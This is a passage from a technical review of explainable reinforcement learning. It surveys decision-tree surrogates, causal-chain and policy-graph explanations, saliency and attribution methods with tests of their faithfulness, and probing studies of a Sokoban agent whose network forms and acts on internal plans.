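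A modified version of CART builds such a tree. It scores each possible test on how well the test separates different actions, different returns and different changes of state, then adds up the three scores using weights that the user chooses. If the user puts all the weight on actions, the result is an ordinary policy tree.

The grid shows what the other two criteria add. The one-test tree puts the top-right cell and the goal cell in the same leaf because the action is "down" in both. A tree that must also predict returns can predict them more accurately by separating the two cells with a test on y, since their values are 0.9 and 1 under the new settings. This test doesn't affect the choice of action, and subtree collapsing would remove it from an ordinary tree, but it is needed to explain the action's purpose. With it, the tree can show the agent going from the left-hand column to the top-right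 cell and then to the goal, where the value is highest and the episode ends.

A program can also use the stored transitions to construct a route. It finds the most probable sequence of leaves between a starting region and an end region, then draws a path through them that follows the average direction of movement in each leaf. Bewley and Lawry applied this to the best-performing neural policy for the Moon landing task in a public collection. They fitted a tree with 450 leaves directly to 100,000 recorded observations of the agent.

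The routes showed behavior that a list of conditions for firing the engines would hardly have revealed. The lander took a wider path when it came from the right. It sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground to reach it, which reduced its reward. It returned smoothly to upright when tilted to one side but tended to overshoot when tilted to the other.

The routes are reconstructions, though, and may never have occurred. The transition probabilities depend only on the current leaf, not on how the agent got there. Even if agents always cross a leaf from left to right or from right to left, the program could draw a route that enters from the left and turns back. Using the same leaves for three kinds of prediction also reduces accuracy. In a simpler task, where a car drives along a road between two walls, a tree with equal weights eventually predicted actions about as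 well as one built only for actions, but predicted returns noticeably worse than one built only for returns.

The returns in the leaves are averages of what the agent received, so they can't show that the agent expected something else, as the blackjack player did.

### Causal chains

People often explain an action by naming a later action that it makes possible. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of how agents played StarCraft II, a strategy game. References to future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the game. A typical explanation was that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers, and trains soldiers so that it can attack.

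*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that produces explanations of this form from a graph. Each node is a quantity in the game, such as the number of barracks, and each arrow shows how an action makes one quantity affect another. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and a program learns the size of each effect while the agent trains. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the quantity that the action changes to the quantities that earn reward. The explanation might be that the agent built a supply depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

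*Distal Explanations* points out a weakness in this. The graph describes the game, so it shows why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. Its remedy is to add a decision tree:

1. Fit a surrogate tree to the agent's recorded states and actions, with no more leaves than there are actions.
2. Find the path to the action in question and list the features it tests.
3. Keep only the features that also lie on the action's causal chain in the graph.
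4. Add the goal from the end of the chain.
5. Use a small recurrent network, trained on sequences of the agent's moves, to predict which later action the current one makes possible.

The resulting explanation might be that the agent trains a marine because it has fewer than 18 units, and that training one will enable it to attack, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. This explanation includes a triggering condition, a next step and a purpose.

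But the researchers, not the agent, supplied the goal in the graph. For CoinRun, they would presumably have drawn a chain ending at the coin, and the program would have explained every step to the right as a way of reaching the coin, even when the agent ran past it.

The third step can also remove important evidence, because its filter makes explanations more sensible by treating the agent as sensible. In Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle has no causal role in returning the ball, so the filter would probably delete it from the path as irrelevant, even though this feature exposed the agent's shortcut.

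The trees predicted about 97% of the agents' actions in StarCraft II and pole balancing, but only 73% in the Moon landing and 68% for a two-legged walker.

The researchers then tested the explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Participants watched an agent, asked why it did or didn't take certain actions, and then answered four questions about what would happen next in new videos. Each person saw a different type of explanation in each scenario. The table shows the share of correct answers.

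| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Chain, tree and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two figures for the causal chain in the first scenario.) The full explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the causal chain only in the last. There, participants had to say what they would do next to help the agent. An explanation naming the action that becomes possible next is very useful for that, and it may have taught them more about the order in which to build things than about this particular agent.

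No group saw the tree without the graph or without the predicted action, so the experiment can't show how much the tree contributed. The graph was also drawn by hand, which the researchers call a weakness because it may be infeasible in larger domains. Madumal and colleagues' earlier study, with 120 participants, also found that people predicted the agent's behaviour better with causal explanations, but it found no significant effect on their trust in the agent.

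### Policy graphs with proposed goals

In a *policy graph*, the arrows are based on counts instead of being made by hand. The nodes are simplified states that people can describe, such as "holding an onion, the pot is empty", and the arrows show how often the agent took each action in a state and where it ended up. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) note in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that such a graph can be used to find when an agent takes an action, or what it does in a given situation, but has no information about the agent's goals.

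A user adds goals as hypotheses by proposing something the agent might want, such as delivering soup. The method then calculates from the graph how strongly the agent intends to do it at any moment. The user can ask what the agent wants to do now, how it plans to do it, and how a particular action helps or hinders the goal. This requires only observations of the agent, not access to its reward function or policy.

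A natural measure of intention on the grid is the probability that the agent will reach a proposed goal if it keeps following its policy. For the one-test tree, this probability is 1 for both the bottom-right cell and the right-hand column. The graph can rule out a goal the agent regularly fails to reach, but it can't distinguish between goals on the same route.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues know that people readily see intentions where there are none, and they think it is better to quantify such guesses than to leave them informal. That seems right, but their workflow also lets a user who finds regions with no apparent intention propose new goals to account for them, or describe the states differently. A user who does this for long enough will probably find a goal to fit almost any behaviour, so they should also test any proposed goal on episodes they didn't see while choosing it.

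### Behaviour trees with named subgoals

Designers can also build the goals into the policy. A *behaviour tree*, a format common in video games and robotics, organises actions under the tasks they belong to. A *sequence* node carries out its parts in order, moving on only when each one succeeds. A *fallback* node tries its parts in turn until one succeeds. The program starts again from the root at every step.

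For the grid, the root could be a sequence named "reach the goal cell" with two parts:

- "Reach the right-hand column": check whether x > 1, and if not, move right.
- "Reach the bottom row": check whether y ≤ 1, and if not, move down.

Each part is a fallback, which succeeds at once if its condition already holds. In the top-left cell, x is not above 1, so the agent moves right. The active branch is "reach the goal cell, reach the right-hand column, move right". At the next step, the first part succeeds, and the agent moves down under "reach the bottom row". The agent takes the same route as with the one-test tree, but each action now comes with a subgoal and the larger task it serves.

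The behaviour-tree format alone doesn't show how a goal is reached. Rewriting the one-test tree as a behaviour tree, with a fallback that goes right if x ≤ 1 and otherwise goes down, adds no information about the goal. Branch names help, but a designer could choose the wrong ones. The conditions offer some protection because they tie a name to something a program can check. Suppose a CoinRun agent had a branch called "get the coin" that ran a learned controller and then checked whether the agent had the coin. The name would be wrong whenever the controller simply ran right, but the failed check at the end of the level would show that there was a problem.

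Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work in a similar way, usually with a high-level policy that chooses a subtask and low-level policies that carry it out. Saulières lists 20 such works, 12 of which focus on making the policies interpretable. In four of them, the policies have labels or descriptions in terms that people understand. The low-level policies are often neural networks, so a reader may learn which subtask an action belongs to but not why the network chose that action.

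### Search trees

A planner can show its reasons for an action in another kind of tree, the *search tree*. The tests in a decision tree concern the present state, and the policy follows a single path through them. In a search tree, the root is the present state, the branches are possible actions, and the nodes below are the states that might follow. The planner explores many branches before it acts, then builds a new tree for the next decision.

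In a two-player game, for example, the planner might have three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent two replies to each. An *evaluation function* gives every resulting position a score, with higher scores better for the planner. The planner assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that leads to the lowest score.

| Move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|
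| A | 5 and 3 | 3 |
| B | 2, other reply not examined | At most 2 |
| C | 6 and 4 | 4 |

The planner examines A first and finds that it is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a score of 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2 and can't be better than A. The planner therefore skips the rest of that branch, a shortcut called *alpha–beta pruning*. It then examines C and chooses it. Alpha–beta pruning saves work and, unlike cutting branches from a decision tree, doesn't change how good the chosen move is.

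Someone who asks "why not B?" can now learn that the opponent had a reply to B that would have left the planner worse off than A would. A path through a decision tree doesn't contain this information about the future. The explanation is also faithful, because the planner did reject B for this reason.

The recorded reason still depends on the order of the search, much as a decision path depends on the order of its tests. If the planner had examined C first, it would have rejected B by comparing it with C's value of 4. Search trees are also too big to read in full. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead produces 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. A person would normally see only the expected line of play and perhaps the reply that ruled out a particular alternative.

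More importantly, the explanation is only as accurate as the planner's model of the game. The conclusion that B was worse than A assumes that the opponent's reply was possible, that the opponent would choose it, and that the resulting position deserved a score of 2. If the evaluation function had given that position a 7, the planner would have had to examine the other reply. If the other reply had scored 5, B would have been the best move.

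A planner's model can also be wrong about what its actions do. Suppose a new wall separates the top-right cell of the grid from the goal, but the planner's model doesn't include it. The planner may go right from the top-left cell because its plan is to go down next. This plan correctly explains the choice, even though it can't succeed.

In the example, the search shows why a 2 rules out B, but not why the evaluation function gave the position a 2. A reader can check the function if it is a formula that counts pieces, but if it is a neural network, the explanation of every move depends on a number from a black box.

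## Post-hoc explanations of neural policies and tests of their faithfulness

Anyone who can run a neural network can change its input and see how the output changes. Many post-hoc explanations of single actions come from such experiments, which test the network that chose the action rather than a surrogate tree.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a picture of the agent's input in which the brighter areas mattered more to its output. The gradient method calculates, for every pixel at once, how fast an output such as the score for "go right" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret, partly because the change that most affects the output may make no visual sense.

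They used *perturbation* instead. Their method blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and measures how far its outputs move:

S = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)², summed over all actions a

Here zₐ is the network's score for action a on the original screen, and z′ₐ is its score on the blurred one. Repeating this for patches across the screen gives the map.

On the grid, the input is x and y, so the map has two entries. Suppose a network outputs the action values calculated earlier with γ = 0.99, and the agent breaks ties in the order right, down, left, up, so it goes right from the top-left cell. "Removing" x means replacing 0.5 with 1.5, the only other value it can take. The network then gives its outputs for the top-right cell, where the value of "down" is 0.99 higher than in the top-left cell and that of "up" is 0.98 higher, so S = ½(0.99² + 0.98²) = 0.97. Replacing y gives the outputs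 for the bottom-left cell, where "right" is 0.99 higher and "left" is 0.98 higher, so S is again 0.97.

The map gives x and y equal importance, but changing x makes the agent go down instead of right, while changing y doesn't affect its choice. The formula adds up changes for all four actions, whether or not they affect the choice. Other methods use only the chosen action's value or its *advantage*, which is that value minus the value of the best action in the same state.

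| Measure | Effect of replacing x | Effect of replacing y |
|---|---|---|
| S, over all actions | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Change in the value of "right" | 0 | +0.99 |
| Change in the advantage of "right" | −0.99 | 0 |

Only the advantage identifies the coordinate that determined the move. The value of "right" rises when y changes because the agent is then closer to the goal, which reflects its situation rather than its choice. All three measurements are correct, so a reader has to know which one a map shows.

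### Feature attribution

SHAP is a widely used attribution method based, like SILVER, on Shapley values. It credits each feature with the change in the average output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features' values can be revealed.

Suppose a network has learned to go right if both coordinates are at most 1, and down otherwise. In the top-left cell it goes down. If we count "down" as 1 and "right" as 0, the network's average output over the four cells is 0.75. If only that cell's x is known, the average is 0.5, because the network goes down from one of the two left-hand cells. If only its y is known, the average is 1, because the network goes down from both top cells.

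- If x comes first, x contributes 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and y contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- If y comes first, y contributes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and x contributes 0.

The averages are −0.125 for x and 0.375 for y. SHAP gives the most credit to y, which alone is the sufficient reason for this move. It also gives x a negative value, meaning that x weighs against going down. That is true on average over the grid, but x makes no difference once y is greater than 1.

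The two values add up to 0.25, the difference between this output and the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers use such a match to measure faithfulness, although methods designed to produce it pass trivially.

### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar state in which the policy would have acted differently. In the last example, it might be "if y had been 0.5, the agent would have gone right". It names the same feature as a contrastive reason and also gives a new value for that feature. Saulières notes that such explanations are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning.

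For a network, someone has to search for the alternative state. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) does this for policies that learned from reward to plan delivery routes for 50 customers:

1. Measure the gap between the network's score for the chosen customer and its score for the best permitted alternative.
2. For each of seven kinds of change, such as a larger vehicle or a later deadline, use the gradient to estimate how much change would close the gap. If the gap is 2 and each extra unit of capacity closes 0.5 of it, the estimate is 4 units.
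3. Discard any change that is impossible or too large.
4. Try up to three of the smallest changes that remain, each with a margin of 5%, running the policy again each time.

The search found a change that worked at 32% to 49% of steps, depending on the policy. It uses the gradient only to propose changes and then tests them on the policy itself, so a successful counterfactual is true of the policy. A failed search does not show that no such change exists, because the search tries so few.

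### Randomising the weights

Saliency maps and attributions don't include a check of whether they are faithful to the policy, so researchers have devised separate tests. One is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five saliency-map methods on 1,000 states from each of four games by randomising the networks one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. Most of the maps changed considerably, but those from Greydanus and colleagues' method depended little on the output layer, which influences the action most directly. This dependence increased greatly when Huber and colleagues changed the method's formula to consider only the chosen action.

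LIME, another of the five methods, also seemed to fail by one measure of similarity. It divides the screen into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so the edges between segments stay in the map whatever the network has learned. Huber and colleagues think the fault probably lay in the measure, because it was sensitive to edges.

### Removing or restoring the top-ranked features

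A saliency map can depend on the policy's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test for this by removing the features an explanation marks as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs.

Huber and colleagues did the reverse by covering the whole screen, then uncovering 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. They measured how quickly the network's original output returned. As a baseline, they uncovered pixels in the order given by a random map. The table shows the results for SARFA, a method designed for reinforcement learning, when they measured the advantage of the chosen action. Higher scores are better.

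| Game | SARFA, black cover | Random map, black cover | SARFA, noise cover | Random map, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA beats the random map in every game when the cover is black and loses in every game when it is random noise, though some of the losses are small compared with the variation between states. When the researchers made SARFA's maps with noise instead, the results largely reversed, with its scores improving under noise and falling to about the level of the random map under black. A map made by blacking out pixels therefore shows how the network responds to black pixels, which may not be how it responds to other changes.

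None of the five methods did well on every version of the test. SHAP can also do poorly outside reinforcement learning. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average score on an insertion test was lower than a random ranking's.

Attributions for Afifi's routing policies did better. Altering the one customer or depot that the gradient method ranked highest changed the policy's choice 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 12% to 27% for policies with random weights. This comparison doesn't show how often altering an arbitrary customer would change a trained policy's choice. Also, if the top-ranked customer is often the one the vehicle was about to visit, we would expect altering that customer to change the choice.

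Two other attribution methods scored within 0.02 of the gradient method, yet the three gave different accounts of what mattered. For one policy, the gradient method assigned about 60% of the weight to capacity and demand, while another method assigned the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. A dispatcher would get a different explanation from each method and could not use this test to decide which to believe.

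Removing a feature can also have effects that appear only later in an episode. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied a robot policy that receives two camera views, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. They divided each task into phases and calculated a Shapley value for each input in each phase. To do this, they replaced inputs with average values, ran the whole task again and recorded whether the robot succeeded. They then removed the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much of the robot's success disappeared:

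| Ranking | Score for lost success |
|---|---|
| Shapley values based on the whole task | 0.810 |
| Removing one input at a time and running the whole task | 0.780 |
| Change in the next action only | 0.670 |
| Random | 0.278 |

The test measures task success, which favors the two rankings based on whole tasks over the one based on the next action. Even so, an input can barely affect the next action and still matter to the outcome. The difference between the top two rankings was not statistically clear, and the Shapley values take a lot of computation. With 12 to 24 combinations of input and phase, the 128 orders that Kim and Park sampled require 1,664 to 3,200 runs per task. The policy is a large vision-and-language model, not a typical reinforcement-learning agent, but for any policy whose actions affect its later inputs, an input's effect on the next action can differ from its effect on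 the outcome.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Covering or blurring pixels produces screens that the game would never show. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the game's state instead, so every altered screen was one the game could draw.

A review of 90 papers found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents' behaviour, 46 claims in total. All the claims were based on reading the maps' bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test at all, such as the claim that an agent in a submarine game saw a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. When researchers added a pellet beside the route, the agent went past without collecting it.

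Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow. They tested three such hypotheses using gradient maps, perturbation maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

The first concerned Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall of bricks. Agents are often said to aim the ball at a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

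This result is evidence against the hypothesis, but the map may still be accurate. If a network responds strongly to a gap in one place and weakly to a gap in another, an uneven map describes it correctly.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers hypothesised that the agent used the score as a guide to its place on a familiar route. They altered the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, randomising it, fixing it for the whole game, and counting it down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, yet the score's salience stayed close to its original pattern.

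For the object-masking maps, changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27. The main text reports all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but according to the figures in the appendix, three of the four are significant. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent but gave almost no indication of which changes to the score would do the most harm.

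The last hypothesis was that the agent in Amidar had learned to watch for nearby threats, because enemies seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, brightness and distance were only weakly related, and the strongest correlation for any of the five enemies was −0.28. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, all the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, so the tests barely supported the pattern people had seen in the maps.

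Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" and can't support explanations by themselves. Their study shows that plausible hypotheses based on these maps can fail, and that a fairly simple experiment can reveal when they do. They tested agents trained with only one algorithm on two games, so how often such hypotheses fail remains unknown from this study.

### Testing written explanations in 2026

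Some recent systems use a language model to run explanation tools and describe the results in plain English. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured how faithful such descriptions are. They used different rewards to train three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Their benchmark has 41 questions about what these policies do.

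To score an explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a change to the state and the action the policy should then take. A program makes each change and runs the policy, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 |
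| The same, after the model reflects on its draft | 0.18 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 |
| Language model that tests its claims on the policy | 0.46 |

The tools include SHAP, a counterfactual search and a method that picks out important moments. In the last row, the system breaks its draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. For example, if the draft says the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron from the state and see whether the action changes. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

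Asking the model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference, so the gain came from running the policy. All the explanations written by a language model scored at least 0.95 for fluency on average, so readers could not have used fluency to pick out the more faithful ones.

Even the best score is below one half, but this is not the share of statements that are true. Each explanation generates its own test, so one that makes a few simple claims may generate an easier test than one that describes a broad strategy. The comparison also favours the system that checks its claims, because that system learns how the policy responds to edited states and the score depends on such responses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they gave no other system the same number of extra runs and had no human participants.

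### What the methods do well

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps in a case where they knew the right answer. They added a few pixels to the top of the screen in three Atari games. For some agents, these pixels revealed which move an expert would make, and for others they were random. Both kinds of agent played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished them, because only the agents with useful hints relied on those pixels. The method succeeded here, although a strong cue in a fixed place is probably easier to find than most.

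They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without the maps, 35.5% correctly identified the agent with random hints as having the more robust strategy, compared with 58.1% when the maps were shown. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement.

Researchers have also used maps to form hypotheses that later evidence supported. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Pong agent's map hardly highlighted the ball as it approached, and they inferred that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. Atrey and colleagues list this inference among the untested claims, but Blüml and colleagues later found that most of the Pong networks they tested relied on the opponent. Those were different agents, so the result doesn't confirm the original inference, but the map had indicated a weakness worth testing.

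Replacing a network with a tree can reduce the agent's reward, but explaining the network by changing its inputs does not. Even when Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) built the explanation into the network, in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, by adding a component that produces saliency maps as the agent plays, performance stayed similar.

### Whether post-hoc explanation itself is at fault

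The evidence supports using a saliency map to decide what to test next, but not inferring the policy's strategy from it. It also gives no reason to trust an attribution just because it looks sensible or adds up correctly.

Some of the failures are specific to particular methods. Greydanus and colleagues' maps depended little on the output layer because their formula counted every action, and a different formula largely fixed this. The dependence on black or noisy pixels is harder to avoid, because any method that removes a feature must put something in its place. Sufficient reasons for a tree's actions have a similar problem with impossible states. A deployed tree avoids the problem only when we ask which tests it ran.

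Post-hoc explanations can be faithful. Rudin's argument against surrogates doesn't apply to a counterfactual such as "if y had been 0.5, the agent would have gone right", and running the network once with y set to 0.5 shows whether it is true. But that run tests only one change to one state, while the path through a deployed tree gives the action for every state that meets its conditions.

These experiments also don't show how a network turns its input into an action. Two networks that give the same outputs for every input have the same perturbation maps, Shapley values and counterfactuals, even if one predicts where the ball will go and the other has memorised what to do in each position. Researchers have to examine the networks' internal representations to tell them apart.

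## Goals, plans and written reasons in neural policies

A network that works out its later moves before it acts must hold them in its activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular state. Anyone who found them there could say what the agent was about to do next and where that would lead. A decision path doesn't include this information. A few networks now provide a direct test of the popular claim that black-box policies *cannot* explain their choices.

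### Reading a concept and changing it

A *probe* is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. A researcher runs the agent, records its activations, labels each state with the concept (such as "in the top row") and fits the probe to these examples. A *linear* probe gives each class k a score,

score of class k = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that class. It then picks the class with the highest score.

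An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the policy may not use it. Suppose a network for the four-cell grid has two hidden units, one that copies x and one that copies y, and the agent goes right if the first unit is at most 1 and down otherwise. A probe on the second unit can predict perfectly whether the agent is in the top row, yet y has no effect on the agent's action.

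In a *causal intervention*, researchers change the activations while the agent is running and record how its behaviour changes. In the top-left cell, the two units hold 0.5 and 1.5. Setting the second to 0.5 leaves the agent going right, but setting the first to 1.5 sends it down, so this network uses x and ignores y. Intervening on activations can target things that aren't on the screen, such as a move the agent will make ten steps later, whereas blurring part of the screen only changes the network's input.

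A probe might also compute the concept itself from whatever input information the activations preserve, so researchers usually train a second probe on the raw input and check that it does much worse.

### A Sokoban agent that plans without a planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, without being given a planner or a model of the game. Its network has three layers of memory with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before every move.

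Agents of this design were already known to solve more levels when they had to wait a few steps before moving. That looks like thinking, but a large set of rules of thumb might produce the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore set three requirements for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for two concepts on each square:

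- *Agent approach direction*: will the agent step onto this square later, and if so, from which side will it come next time?
- *Box push direction*: will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, which way will the next push go?

Each concept has five classes (up, down, left, right and never). The correct class depends on the rest of the episode, so a probe that predicts it from the current activations is predicting the agent's future behavior.

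The smallest probes used the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, so with five classes each probe had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more. Because most squares belong to the class "never", the score counted all five classes equally, which gave little credit for predicting "never" everywhere. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly improved its score, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for a square at that square.

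The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels a longer route that worked replaced an obvious one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves more closely as the network kept updating. The decoded plans had flaws, though, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route.

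To find out whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box either way. Left alone, it took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

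new g = g + wₖ

This always raises the probe's score for class k, because wₖ · (g + wₖ) = wₖ · g + wₖ · wₖ and the last term is positive. But the agent doesn't use the probe, so it will change its route only if the network uses its activations in a similar way. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers added random weights of about the same size.

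| Layer | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's route varied by more than 30 points between sets. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can divert the agent. But the probe's weights did much better in every layer except the first layer for boxes, where the gap was smaller. The decoded plans also changed with the behaviour, so the agent seems to have taken the long route because it had formed a different plan.

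Saved copies of the network from the first 50 million moves of training give some further support. The better a probe could read the two concepts in a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given time to wait.

### How the network builds its plans

The interventions show that the agent uses its plans, but not how it makes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand all 96 channels of a network of the same design, trained for two billion steps. They hardly needed probes, because in many channels a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

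| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future movements of boxes, one direction each | 20 |
| Future movements of the agent, one direction each | 10 |
| Movements in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. Erasing what they carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just because there are more path channels.

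The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing four of the next-action channels worked 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because those channels feed the output almost directly. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, a more informative result because they hold the plan. Editing through a probe for box movements, as earlier researchers had done, worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and editing through the probe only 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent's channels scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

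The weights between these channels show how a plan grows. Take a row of five squares with a box on the first and a target on the fifth. The plan has to say "push right" on squares 1 to 4. In an idealised version, it forms like this:

1. The network recognises the box and the target, and activates "push right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target.
2. One set of weights copies an activation to the next square in the direction of the push, which activates square 2. Another copies it backwards, which activates square 3. The two halves now meet.
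3. The target and the box send negative signals that stop the plan from running past either end.

Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the route continues straight where it can. When several directions compete on the same square, they suppress one another until only the strongest is left.

Walls also produce negative activations. The same copying weights carry these back along a route, erasing it. In one level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned and ran into a wall. The negative signal spread back from the wall and weakened that route, and the other branch at the junction, which led to the solution, became active. Forcing the activations at the wall to be positive made the plan go straight through the wall. A similar test on cases from 512 levels stopped the erasing 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves, but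 only 48.9% in channels for the next ten or so moves, where other mechanisms also suppress routes.

### A preference that the behaviour hides

The Sokoban agent loses 0.1 points for every step and usually takes the shortest route, but an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that saving steps doesn't fully explain its choices. They started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, it took the shorter one.

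The network takes whichever route connects first. If two connect at the same time, it takes the one with the stronger activation. Routes grow at a steady rate, so it normally takes the shortest one without comparing lengths. The penalty for each step shaped this mechanism in training, but nothing in the path channels represents that penalty. Neither watching the agent nor copying its behaviour into a tree would have revealed this.

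Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say they have shown that a trained agent can be a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues goals by running its own search. The network builds, compares and discards routes, which is a kind of search. Whether this counts as optimising a goal depends on how strictly one defines "optimising", because they found only parts of a model of the game, and the strength of a route resembles a value estimate only in some ways.

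Their account was good enough to repair a fault. The agent had trained on small boards, and on large ones its plans faded before the two halves could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide, where it had failed beyond 15, and another kind of level up to 40 squares wide. (The main text gives the factor for the largest board as 1.4, but the appendix reports that 1.4 left the plan going round in a loop.)

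### What a plan adds to a path, and what is still missing

A path through a decision tree for Sokoban might end in "the box is to the right of the player, so go right". Before the agent moves, the neural policy's path channels show where that box will later go and which target it will reach. They also show which of two equally good routes the agent will take, because both routes appear in the activations at first and then one fades. Yau and colleagues showed that the value of a state can't reveal this choice.

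But the account is far from complete. Besides the 21 channels without a label, Taufeeque and colleagues list behaviour they can't explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another, then returns to the first, and they don't know what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Their labels are also approximate. A simple formula based on actual future moves correlated 66.4% with the activations in the box channels and 50.8% with those in the agent's channels.

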